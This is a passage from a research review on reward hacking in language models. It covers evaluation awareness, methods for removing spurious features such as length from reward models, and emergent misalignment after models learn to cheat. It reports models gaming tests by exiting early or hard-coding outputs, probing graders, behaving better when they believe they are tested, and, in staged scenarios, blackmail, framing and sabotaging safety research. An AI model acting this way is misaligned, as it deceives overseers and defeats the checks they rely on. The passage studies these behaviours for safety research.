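A model may cheat less often because it no longer tries to, or because the test offers fewer opportunities, as when Zhong and colleagues hid the unit tests from their agents. Fewer opportunities cannot explain the differences between models in Gray Swan's table if every model faced the same scenarios. But a model could still do well because it recognises that it is being tested, or because its developers trained it to avoid similar loopholes. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers cannot train models on them directly, but they can still train them on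 similar ones.

Kouremetis found that discouraging one kind of cheating can encourage another. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the system that ran the challenges. A test that detected only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

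To find out whether recognising a test affects how often a model cheats, peralice used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1, the previous version, cheated only slightly less with the added line, at 53% compared with 57%.

The obvious explanation is that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it believes someone is testing it, as one would expect from a reward-seeking model that thinks honesty will earn a good grade. But the line may have worked as a hint about what the user wanted, and ImpossibleBench showed how sensitive models can be to such wording. A line that asks for honest work without mentioning a test would be a useful control. The findings, which peralice calls very tentative, include signs that Fable 5.2 exploited weak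 graders and made false claims about its work roughly as often as Opus 5.5, although it took fewer of the obvious opportunities to cheat.

Developers' own reports, called system cards, leave the question open. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the later card for Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that it had treated an audit as a test and let this affect a significant choice. An AI judge found such signs in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that the card gives little or no information about whether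 this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Evidence from ordinary use would avoid this problem, but it is hard to calculate a rate of reward hacking from it. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents, and an AI classifier labelled 217 of its 3,607 reports as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint, and users may never notice a hack that succeeds.

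## Can training make a reward model ignore spurious features?

Training can make a reward model much less sensitive to a spurious feature, especially a simple one such as length or a stock phrase. Some methods require a developer to name the feature first, while others try to work without this. It is less clear how much these methods improve the policy that developers then train with the reward model, because a correction can go too far or push the policy towards another feature.

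### Making scores look alike at every length

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues want a reward model whose score stays the same when only the spurious feature changes. Training for this directly would require counterfactual pairs, which are hard to write, so they settle for making the score statistically independent of the feature, a condition they can check on ordinary data. For length, they sort answers into bins from short to long and penalise the reward model when the distribution of scores differs between bins.

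Their measure of the difference between two bins is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD(P, Q) = max over f of (E_P[f(r)] − E_Q[f(r)])²

where P and Q are the distributions of the score r in the two bins, and f can be any function from a family of smooth functions. If f could only be the score itself, this would compare the averages. A richer family also detects differences in spread or shape. The training loss becomes

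L = preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of bins and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Independence does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose padding raises the score of every mathematics answer from 0 to 1 and lowers the score of every history answer from 1 to 0. If both subjects are equally common among short and long answers, half the answers of each length score 0 and half score 1. The penalty for dependence between score and length is then zero, although padding changes every score.

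Wang and colleagues call independence a necessary condition, meaning that every invariant reward model would satisfy it. This holds in their causal graph, where the part of an answer that length does not affect is unrelated to length, but it fails when a common cause links length to quality. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, a reward model that scored only whether an answer was good would be invariant, but it would still incur the penalty because its average score would be higher for long answers. The same problem appears in the least-squares example, where length and quality have a correlation of 0.8. Making the score uncorrelated with length requires a weight of −0.8 on length for every 1 on the model's reading of quality, so padding an answer would lower its score.

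A second, conditional variant compares the bins separately for answers labellers chose and answers they rejected. This avoids much of the problem, because the reward model can then score long answers higher on average if labellers chose more of them.

Wang and colleagues tested both variants on sycophancy by planting a correlation. Each question included an answer suggested by the user. The chosen response began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of cases, and the rejected response did in the other 20%. They trained a policy against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of the questions. The conditional penalty reduced that share to 19.78%, and the unconditional one reduced it to 62.64%.

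These figures exaggerate the change if the phrase remained common. A policy that independently used it in 97% of its answers to every question would use it in all 50 answers to only about 22% of questions. The user's suggestion was also always correct in this dataset, so "Yes, you are right" was true, and the experiment measured the policy's tendency to use that phrase rather than its tendency to endorse mistakes.

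In another experiment, every positive review in the training data mentioned a particular subject, such as price or music. Policies trained to classify reviews then tended to misjudge reviews that mentioned it. On restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty cut the measure of bias from 18.88 to 0.52 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. On IMDB film reviews, it cut the average size of the bias from 18.2 to 6.2, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the subject fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. A classifier that guessed at random would have no bias, so part of that reduction may reflect lost information. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias only to 11.7 but raised accuracy to 88.0%.

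For discrimination, the researchers grouped demographic terms into 60 bins. The average effect of age, race and gender on the policy's decisions fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when the prompts only implied a person's gender, the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 under the conditional penalty. Neither variant was consistently better across these tests, and Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between them to future work.

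### Training on padded copies

If a developer can pad an answer without changing its quality, the padded copy provides a more direct lesson. The developer adds the original and the copy to the training data as a tie, with the loss

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between their scores. This loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. The tied pairs that Moya and colleagues used for direct preference optimisation work in a similar way.

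In the least-squares example, suppose there are as many tied pairs as ordinary answers, and each padded copy is two standard deviations longer than its original. The tied pairs add (2b)² to the average squared error, where b is the weight on length. The best weight on length then falls from 0.4 to about 0.05, and the weight on the reading of quality rises from 0.5 to 0.71. On the original kind of data, the correlation between score and quality drops from 0.91 to 0.87, because the model now uses less of the information that length carries about quality.

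This augmentation depends on padding that makes a response neither better nor worse. If the longer copies contain useful details, the reward model learns from the tie labels to ignore those details. If readers dislike the padding, labelling the pair a tie overrates the longer copy.

ODIN, a 2024 method, reduces a reward model's reliance on response length without new preference pairs. It trains the model with one output for quality and another for length, discourages the quality output from correlating with length, and discards the length output before training the policy. The method works only for features that a developer can measure and has thought to include.

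### Removing a direction from the model's activity

Developers can also correct a reward model after training, as *One Bias After Another* does by removing a direction that tracks a bias. To find the direction for length, the researchers take the model's average internal activity on wordy correct solutions and subtract the average on concise ones. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p. The correction replaces h, the model's representation of an answer, with

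h − α(p·h)p

where α is the strength of the correction. Since the score is w·h + b, this is the same as replacing the weights w with w − α(w·p)p. With α = 1, moving an answer's representation along p no longer affects the score.

The more p overlaps with directions that represent quality, the more the correction weakens the score's response to quality. Suppose the score originally depends on a single direction that represents correctness. The correction removes 4% of the score's response to correctness if the cosine of the angle between that direction and p is 0.2, and 64% if the cosine is 0.8.

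Correcting the length, hedging and position biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length correction used only school mathematics problems, but on RewardBench 2 it cut the correlation between length and score in the older DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. The hedging correction reduced the penalty on uncertain answers in all five reward models. All five still scored a direct answer higher when they could identify the correct one, and a hedged answer higher when they could not. The position correction significantly reduced variation between positions in three of the five.

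The corrected models also picked the best of 64 answers, a test closer to how a reward model affects a policy. On mathematics problems, the average size of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. General questions required new directions built from general prompts.

The right correction strength, α, varied between models. In one test, the reward models scored correct answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence. The researchers measured how well each model's preferred label correlated with whether the model could identify the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 before correction to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1. A developer would therefore need labelled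 examples to set α as well as to find p.

Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement with users' wrong suggestions, without also reducing agreement with their correct ones or causing other problems. The researchers argue that removing a single direction also cannot eliminate the preference for particular language models' writing styles, because style is entangled with content and its effect depends on the prompt.

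### Mixing answers across prompts

Many spurious features have nothing to do with the question. Bold text, for example, looks the same in an answer about cooking as in one about law. A developer can use this fact without knowing which features are spurious. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use it in *RRM* to build new training examples from old ones.

For each prompt, they take its chosen and rejected answers and borrow the chosen and rejected answers to two other random prompts. They then label the new pairs by rule:

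- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, it wins, even if labellers had originally rejected it.
- If neither answer belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Each prompt gives eight pairs of the first kind and six of the second. Liu and colleagues randomly sampled half of these pairs and kept only those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Adding these expanded their data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

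In the original data, the chosen answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. In the eight new pairs with a winner, the winner is as likely to be an originally rejected answer as a chosen one, so before filtering, the winner is the longer answer about half the time. With all eight pairs included, the longer answer would win (0.6 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or about 51%, of the time overall. The same balancing happens for bold text, stock phrases and features that nobody has noticed.

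On RewardBench, the first version of the same standard test, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose most on difficult conversations, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning didn't benefit because irrelevant features matter less in mathematics and code. Another possible reason is that their rule rewards relevance, and a wrong mathematical solution can be as relevant as a right one.

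Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the new pairs removes the causal effect of spurious features on the predicted preference. But a flexible reward model could learn to choose the relevant answer when only one is relevant, and the longer answer when both are. This rule would fit every new label but keep the length bias in the comparisons that matter for training a policy. The proof does not rule this out in practice, because it assumes the spurious feature's effect is separate from the prompt.

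The rule can also mislabel good answers. If the prompt is a harmful request, a polite refusal written for another harmful request might be the best answer available, yet the rule ranks it below the prompt's own rejected answer, which may be harmful. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on safety still rose from 78.5% to 83.9%.

### Changing one cause at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the causes of quality instead. Their method, CROME, asks a large language model, which they call the oracle, to list the qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy or clarity. It then creates three kinds of training pairs:

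1. The oracle makes a good answer worse in one of these qualities, and the original wins.
2. The oracle improves a bad answer in one of these qualities, and the improved version wins.
3. Two answers, original or rewritten, appear under an unrelated question, and the pair is a tie.

The first two kinds should make the reward model respond to causes, and the third should make it ignore whatever else differs between the answers. The training loss is the usual preference loss plus the tie loss from the padding example. As in Liu and colleagues' method, a filter keeps the pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

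A preprint of the work, also called *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), gives a theoretical reason for changing one cause at a time. If two versions of an answer differ only in accuracy, any term in the score that depends on length alone is equal for both and cancels when one subtracts their scores. Under idealised assumptions, the error in the learned reward then has a term proportional to

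√(log(k + ℓ)/m)

where k is the number of causal attributes, ℓ the number of spurious ones and m the number of pairs. With five causal attributes, increasing the spurious ones from 100 to 10,000 makes this term only about 40% larger.

The proof assumes that rewrites are perfect, that attributes are either present or absent, and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Real rewrites violate the last assumption, since making an answer more accurate often makes it longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the ties under unrelated questions to compensate. But those ties have the same weakness as the mixed prompts, because a reward model could give all irrelevant answers the same score and still score longer answers higher among relevant ones.

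CROME did considerably better than that objection might suggest. A 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly averaged 81.2% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.5% with Liu and colleagues' method and 87.8% with CROME. CROME's advantage was larger on 761 pairs whose correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, where the accuracies were 63.5%, 67.7% and 83.2% respectively.

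CROME's gains over Liu and colleagues' method varied widely across 23 changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 5.6 because the gains on a few changes were very large. On one change, which appends code, CROME's accuracy was 31.1 points lower. On RewardBench 2, CROME did better than ordinary training overall but slightly worse at mathematics and at following precise instructions.

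### Who decides what counts as a cause?

Wang and colleagues' penalty requires a person to specify which features are spurious, while CROME uses an oracle to identify the causal features for each question. This is more flexible, since the oracle can count detail as causal when the user requests a detailed report but not when they ask a simple factual question. But the method does not establish that the features the oracle identifies are the ones users or designers care about.

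Srivastava and colleagues tested the choice of attributes by replacing the oracle's attributes with five superficial ones: emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice. Accuracy fell significantly. This shows only that the oracle's list was better than an obviously poor one. A harder test would compare it with lists from different groups of people, on questions where those groups disagree.

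A weaker oracle also reduced the benefit. On the 23 changes, average accuracy was 60.0% with ordinary training, 73.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle, and 67.9% with the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT. The trained reward models beat these two oracles on RewardBench by 2.9 and 2.2 points respectively, so CROME does more than copy its oracle. A reward model could still inherit a particular bias from its oracle, even if its average accuracy is higher.

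The filter may increase the share of training pairs that the oracle mislabelled. Suppose the oracle mislabels 5% of pairs, and an ordinary reward model picks the better answer in 80% of pairs, whether or not the oracle labelled them correctly. If we keep only the pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label, we keep 0.95 × 20% = 19% of the original set as correctly labelled pairs and 0.05 × 80% = 4% as mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to about 17%. Srivastava and colleagues verify the rewritten pairs, which should lower the initial error rate, but the filter may still increase the share of any errors that remain.

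### Shorter answers or better ones?

Both studies also trained policies and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge chooses between a policy's answers and GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Study | Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
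| | ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| | Mixed prompts | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Ordinary | 77.7% | 52.4% | 3,572 |
| | ODIN | 38.5% | 41.5% | 1,866 |
| | Mixed prompts | 79.6% | 56.2% | 3,774 |
| | CROME | 78.5% | 59.9% | 3,445 |

Mixing prompts made answers 29% shorter in the first study but 6% longer in the second, which used different preference data. CROME shortened them by less than 4%, although its reward model was far better at recognising good short answers. A reward model's accuracy on researcher-selected pairs is therefore a poor guide to how long a policy's answers will be. The policies may have improved in other ways, since their length-controlled win rates rose, but those rates came from an AI judge that has its own biases.

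Mixing prompts raised the reward model's accuracy on safety in the first study but lowered it from 77.5% to 74.7% in the second. The method doesn't require a list of spurious features, but its results can still depend heavily on the data.

### Splitting the representation

The methods that add training pairs leave the reward model's design alone. Yang and colleagues change the design so that the score can use only part of what the model represents. Their method, CausalRM, turns the representation h of an answer into two shorter lists of numbers, z^c for causal factors and z^nc for everything else. Several parts then train together:

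- The reward head predicts preferences from z^c alone.
- An adversary tries to predict preferences from z^nc, while the encoder that produces z^nc learns to make this as hard as possible.
- A decoder tries to rebuild h from both lists, so that they keep the information in the original representation.
- Two further penalties limit how much information each list can carry.

Gradient reversal trains the encoder against the adversary. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce its error, but reverses the sign of the gradient passed back to the encoder, so the encoder's updates increase that error.

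Nothing in this procedure distinguishes a cause from a correlate. If length helps to predict labellers' choices, the reward head predicts better when z^c contains length. The adversary also predicts better when z^nc contains it, so training pushes the encoder to remove it from z^nc. Both pressures push a predictive spurious feature into z^c, which is supposed to be causal. The limit on information in z^c may exclude a feature that improves prediction only a little, but in the least-squares example length improves it a lot.

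The experiments are more encouraging than this argument. On mathematics datasets that differed from the training data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.6%. Policies trained with CausalRM answered 89.6% of problems correctly on those datasets, compared with 83.1% for policies trained with ordinary reward models and 88.5% for the best alternative tested. Yang and colleagues also grouped correct mathematics answers by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, even though the last two were set up to target length.

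Removing the adversary raised that standard deviation to 0.13 and lowered accuracy on the new datasets by 4.1 points. The adversary therefore helps, but the experiments do not show that it helps by separating causes from correlates. It could instead help by making training more stable or the representation simpler.

### Reconstructing the question

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how well an answer reflects its prompt. They train a decoder to predict a numerical representation x of the prompt from a sparse representation u of the answer. Each of the 20,000 training prompts has four answers from different sources. The features these answers share probably reflect the prompt, while differences in style should tend to average out.

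The decoder's error on an answer is

s = ‖Lu + b − x‖²

where L and b are learned. A low error means that one can recover the prompt from the answer. Lu and colleagues then train the reward model with the loss

−log σ[(r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r)]

where c and r mark the chosen and rejected answers, and k sets the strength of the correction. Training fits r + ks to the preferences that r alone would normally fit. The resulting reward is therefore the ordinary reward minus ks, so an answer loses points if it is hard to connect to its prompt.

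The decoder had a lower error on the original answer than on another language model's rewrite in a different style 87.7% of the time, though it may partly have detected other changes the rewriter made. It did no better than chance at telling chosen from rejected answers in ordinary preference pairs. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder adds information that human labels lack. It also means that the signal is little help in deciding which of two relevant answers is better.

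Adding the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. But the signal needed an exception for safety, because a refusal can look less relevant to a harmful request than an answer that complies. Lu and colleagues switch the correction off when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set amount. The exception reflects a judgement about what users should get, which cannot be derived from how well an answer matches its prompt.

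### What a planted phrase can test

Several of these studies plant a phrase in the training data and check whether the reward model learns to favour it. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, then added it at random to 30% of the test answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. Liu and colleagues planted the same phrase in 10% of chosen answers. When they later added it to random answers, their reward model picked those answers less often than an ordinary one did.

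The advantage of planting a phrase is that researchers know it adds nothing to quality and know how strongly it correlates with the labels. But a fixed phrase at the start of an answer is unusually easy to separate from everything else. Length is harder to separate because longer answers often contain more information. Agreement with the user is harder still, because whether it is a fault depends on whether the user is right. Consistent with this, direction removal worked for length but failed for agreement.

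The gap between planted and natural features also appears in CausalRM's results. On familiar dialogue data containing the planted phrase, its accuracy was 11.4 points higher than the ordinary reward model's, but on the clean version of the same data it was only 1.7 points higher. A method can therefore be very good at removing an artificial shortcut and still improve accuracy on ordinary preferences only modestly.

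### When a correction goes too far or moves the problem

Removing a preference for long answers can create a preference for short ones, as apparently happened with the four newer reward models in *One Bias After Another*. ODIN may have had a similar problem in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, where it halved the length of the policy's answers but even the length-controlled win rate fell from 52.4% to 41.5%.

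The same amount of correction may not suit every task. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised wordy solutions to mathematics problems, but its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) across the varied answers in RewardBench 2. That correlation might reflect a bias, or longer answers might have been better. Forcing it to zero could increase the penalty in mathematics.

A correction can also work as intended on its target but cause problems elsewhere, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter and more confident. The chatbot's accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but did not change on multiple-choice questions. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged,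 so the penalty caused the change.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 0.4 to length and 0.3 to confident wording. In the base policy's answers, both features have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging. If everything is normally distributed, training at strength k moves the average of each feature by k times its covariance with the score:

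| Score | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 × length + 0.3 × confidence | 0.4k − 0.15k = 0.25k | 0.3k − 0.2k = 0.1k |
| 0.3 × confidence | −0.15k | 0.3k |

Removing length from the score triples the rise in confidence, even though the weight on confidence has not changed, because the preference for length had been limiting that rise. A test of the reward model would correctly show that the correction had removed the length bias and left the weight on confidence unchanged.

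Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a substitution can all produce the same results on a fixed set of test answers, whatever score the tester calculates. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because a trained policy gives different kinds of answers in different proportions from the test set. Correcting several biases at once does not avoid the problem if the developer tests only on fixed data.

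They also examined 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out overcorrection or substitution. They propose testing each correction on the answers it leads to, using at least two starting policies and either further training or a choice among many sampled answers. Developers should then report how length, confidence and sycophancy changed and whether the answers were correct.

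## Does reward hacking make a model unreliable beyond the task it hacked?

Learning to hack a reward sometimes makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In one set of experiments, a large language model that learned to cheat on programming tests became more likely to deceive people and undermine oversight. In another, small models trained with weak tests received reward for thousands of faulty programs, but solved new problems about as well as models trained with much stronger tests.

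### Misconduct after learning to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose tests they could cheat (*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, November 2025). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models then sabotaged research on AI safety, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow behaviour leads to misconduct in unrelated situations.

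Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests are wrong, so correct code fails. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

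The researchers then tested the models in invented situations outside programming. In one, the model reads emails about a planned monitoring system that could detect misaligned AI, and finds information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the project. In another, it works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, which gives it a reason to frame a colleague. An AI auditor also talked with the models in 101 other scenarios, and a judge scored the conversations for deception, help with harmful requests and other misconduct.

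Misconduct increased when the models started to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to cheat or where the tasks were changed to block the cheats. The overall misconduct score, an average of ten measures, was between 0.25 and 0.36 for the five runs where models learned to cheat and no remedy was applied. The scenarios were staged to offer an opportunity for misconduct, and one AI model judged all of them, so the scores do not measure how often the trained models would blackmail or frame someone in ordinary use.

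### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting was the remedy that worked most reliably for MacDiarmid and colleagues. Anthropic describes the method as explicitly asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then using ordinary prompts after training. Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

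The added sentences changed whether cheating broke the rules, but not the cheats themselves or the reward for them. This is good evidence that misconduct spreads because the model connects cheating with bad behaviour in general, perhaps through associations it learned from human writing. A model that writes code to end a test early has less reason to behave like a dishonest person elsewhere if it has been told that ending the test early is fine.

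Inoculation prompting has not worked for everyone. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from it in the models they trained, according to Jose and Stastny, who reused the group's misconduct tests.

Inoculation prompting also requires control over the prompts used in training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to change the model's view of cheating beforehand. They used synthetic document finetuning, which Højmark and colleagues used to change models' beliefs about their graders. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. Afterwards the model described hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did.

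Yet when the model learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. The documents caused some of this, since they had already made the model more likely to act against the monitoring system. Learning to cheat then raised misconduct much further.

The same method worked when Jose and Stastny used it to create a new link. After the model was trained on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made it give more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. It had no such effect on the original model. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could add a new association but not override the existing one between hacking and misconduct. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific collection of documents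 might have worked better. Still, their results are a reason not to judge a remedy by a model's answers about its values.

### Confining what the model learns from cheating

Developers could also try to stop a model from learning to cheat by having a monitor read the model's attempts and subtract reward whenever it detects a hack. But if the monitor recognises copied test outputs and misses programs that exit early, the penalty makes exiting early the best way to earn reward.

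*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT that avoids this problem. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and adds extra parameters to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training on that attempt can change only the extra parameters, which the developer removes at the end of training. The monitor's verdict never affects the reward, so hiding a hack earns the model no extra reward.

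Removing the extra parameters reduced or stopped hacking, including hacks the monitor could not detect, while the model kept what it had learned about the intended task. One likely reason is that the extra parameters had learned a general tendency to hack, so the undetected hacks depended on them too. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), covers models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. In a further experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model learned from a stronger model's work, which contained hacks, without learning to hack.

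Hu and colleagues stress that they used small models and simple monitors. Their results concern hacking on the tasks the models were trained on. If learning to hack causes misconduct elsewhere, GRAFT should reduce that too, but confirming this would require tests like Jose and Stastny's.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also become less reliable without further training, by seeing another model cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, each with its design and main analysis fixed in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Most used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks again came from ImpossibleBench, with instructions to report a faulty test rather than cheat.

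Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and no agent had seen an example of cheating. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence. Team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases without it.

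In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the agents in a team worked on the same problem, and one that is easy to cheat on makes every agent more likely to cheat. To avoid this bias, Vaid planted the record. Adding one accepted cheat to a record with none raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

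An accepted cheat could affect other agents by showing them that cheating is allowed, or by showing them how to do it. There is evidence for both:

- When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The code was the same, so the difference must come from the apparent permission.
- When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. They had little reason to think that cheating was allowed, but they did have an example to follow.

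Vaid tested whether cheating carried over to other tasks by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. However, both problems were in the same conversation, so the agents could still see the earlier cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

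These experiments never changed the model's parameters, so they cannot show that cheating creates a lasting disposition. The small difference between the fresh agents suggests that most of the effect disappears when the conversation ends. The effect could last longer if a company stored accepted cheats in a shared memory or used them as training data. This is roughly how OpenAI's goblins spread from one model to the next.

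How much the agents cheated also depended heavily on the problem. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the cheat first appeared, while on another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

### Thousands of false rewards and little harm

The tests in these experiments were deliberately faulty. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the more ordinary case of tests that happen to miss some bugs. In the main experiment, Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate, automatically generated set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison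 five times.

After 400 training steps, the copy with weak tests was earning 8.37 percentage points more reward than the copy with stronger tests. But on 292 problems that neither copy had trained on, scored with the stronger tests, it did 0.20 points worse. If the extra reward had come from better programming, it should have done better on these problems too.

At 95% confidence, that disadvantage was at most 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had decided in advance to treat as important. But training improved the models' scores by only about two to three points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the benefit.

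Some of the strong tests were faulty, so a program that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones could still be correct. Zhang checked all 2,821 such programs and found that 47.57% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%. Likely causes of the other failures included faulty tests, invalid inputs and time limits. Under an earlier version of the checking rules, the share was 68.84%, but each revision reduced the number of programs counted as wrong.

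A check that takes little compute could predict, before training, where false rewards would be common. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of the programs that passed the weak tests were false passes, meaning they failed the strong tests. On tasks where this share was above zero, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. A developer could use the same check to decide which tests to repair first.

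### Selecting errors or learning to exploit them

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests. False passes made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. Their share should have grown if the model had been learning to exploit the tests. On the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests that the model had not settled on one trick. When Zhang sampled new programs from untrained models and kept those that passed the weak tests, the characteristic wrong outputs were at least as common as after training in 9 of 11 cases.

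The training method helps explain this. Zhang used GRPO, which generates several programs for the same task and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Suppose that, out of eight programs, three are correct, two are wrong but pass the tests, and three fail. The average reward is 5/8, so every passing program scores 0.375 above average, and the reward doesn't favour the wrong programs over the correct ones.

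The earlier formula for the best policy at optimisation strength k gives the same result. If a wrong program w and a correct program c receive the same score, then

π_k(w) / π_k(c) = π_base(w) / π_base(c)

for every k. As an invented example, suppose a model initially writes a correct program 40% of the time, a wrong program that passes 10% of the time, and a failing program 50% of the time. Even with unlimited optimisation, wrong programs will remain a fifth of those that pass. But the failing programs disappear, so the model ends up with 80% correct programs and 20% wrong ones. Selection has doubled the number of wrong programs that pass, and strong tests would have led to 100% correct programs. It can therefore do harm without teaching the model anything about the tests.

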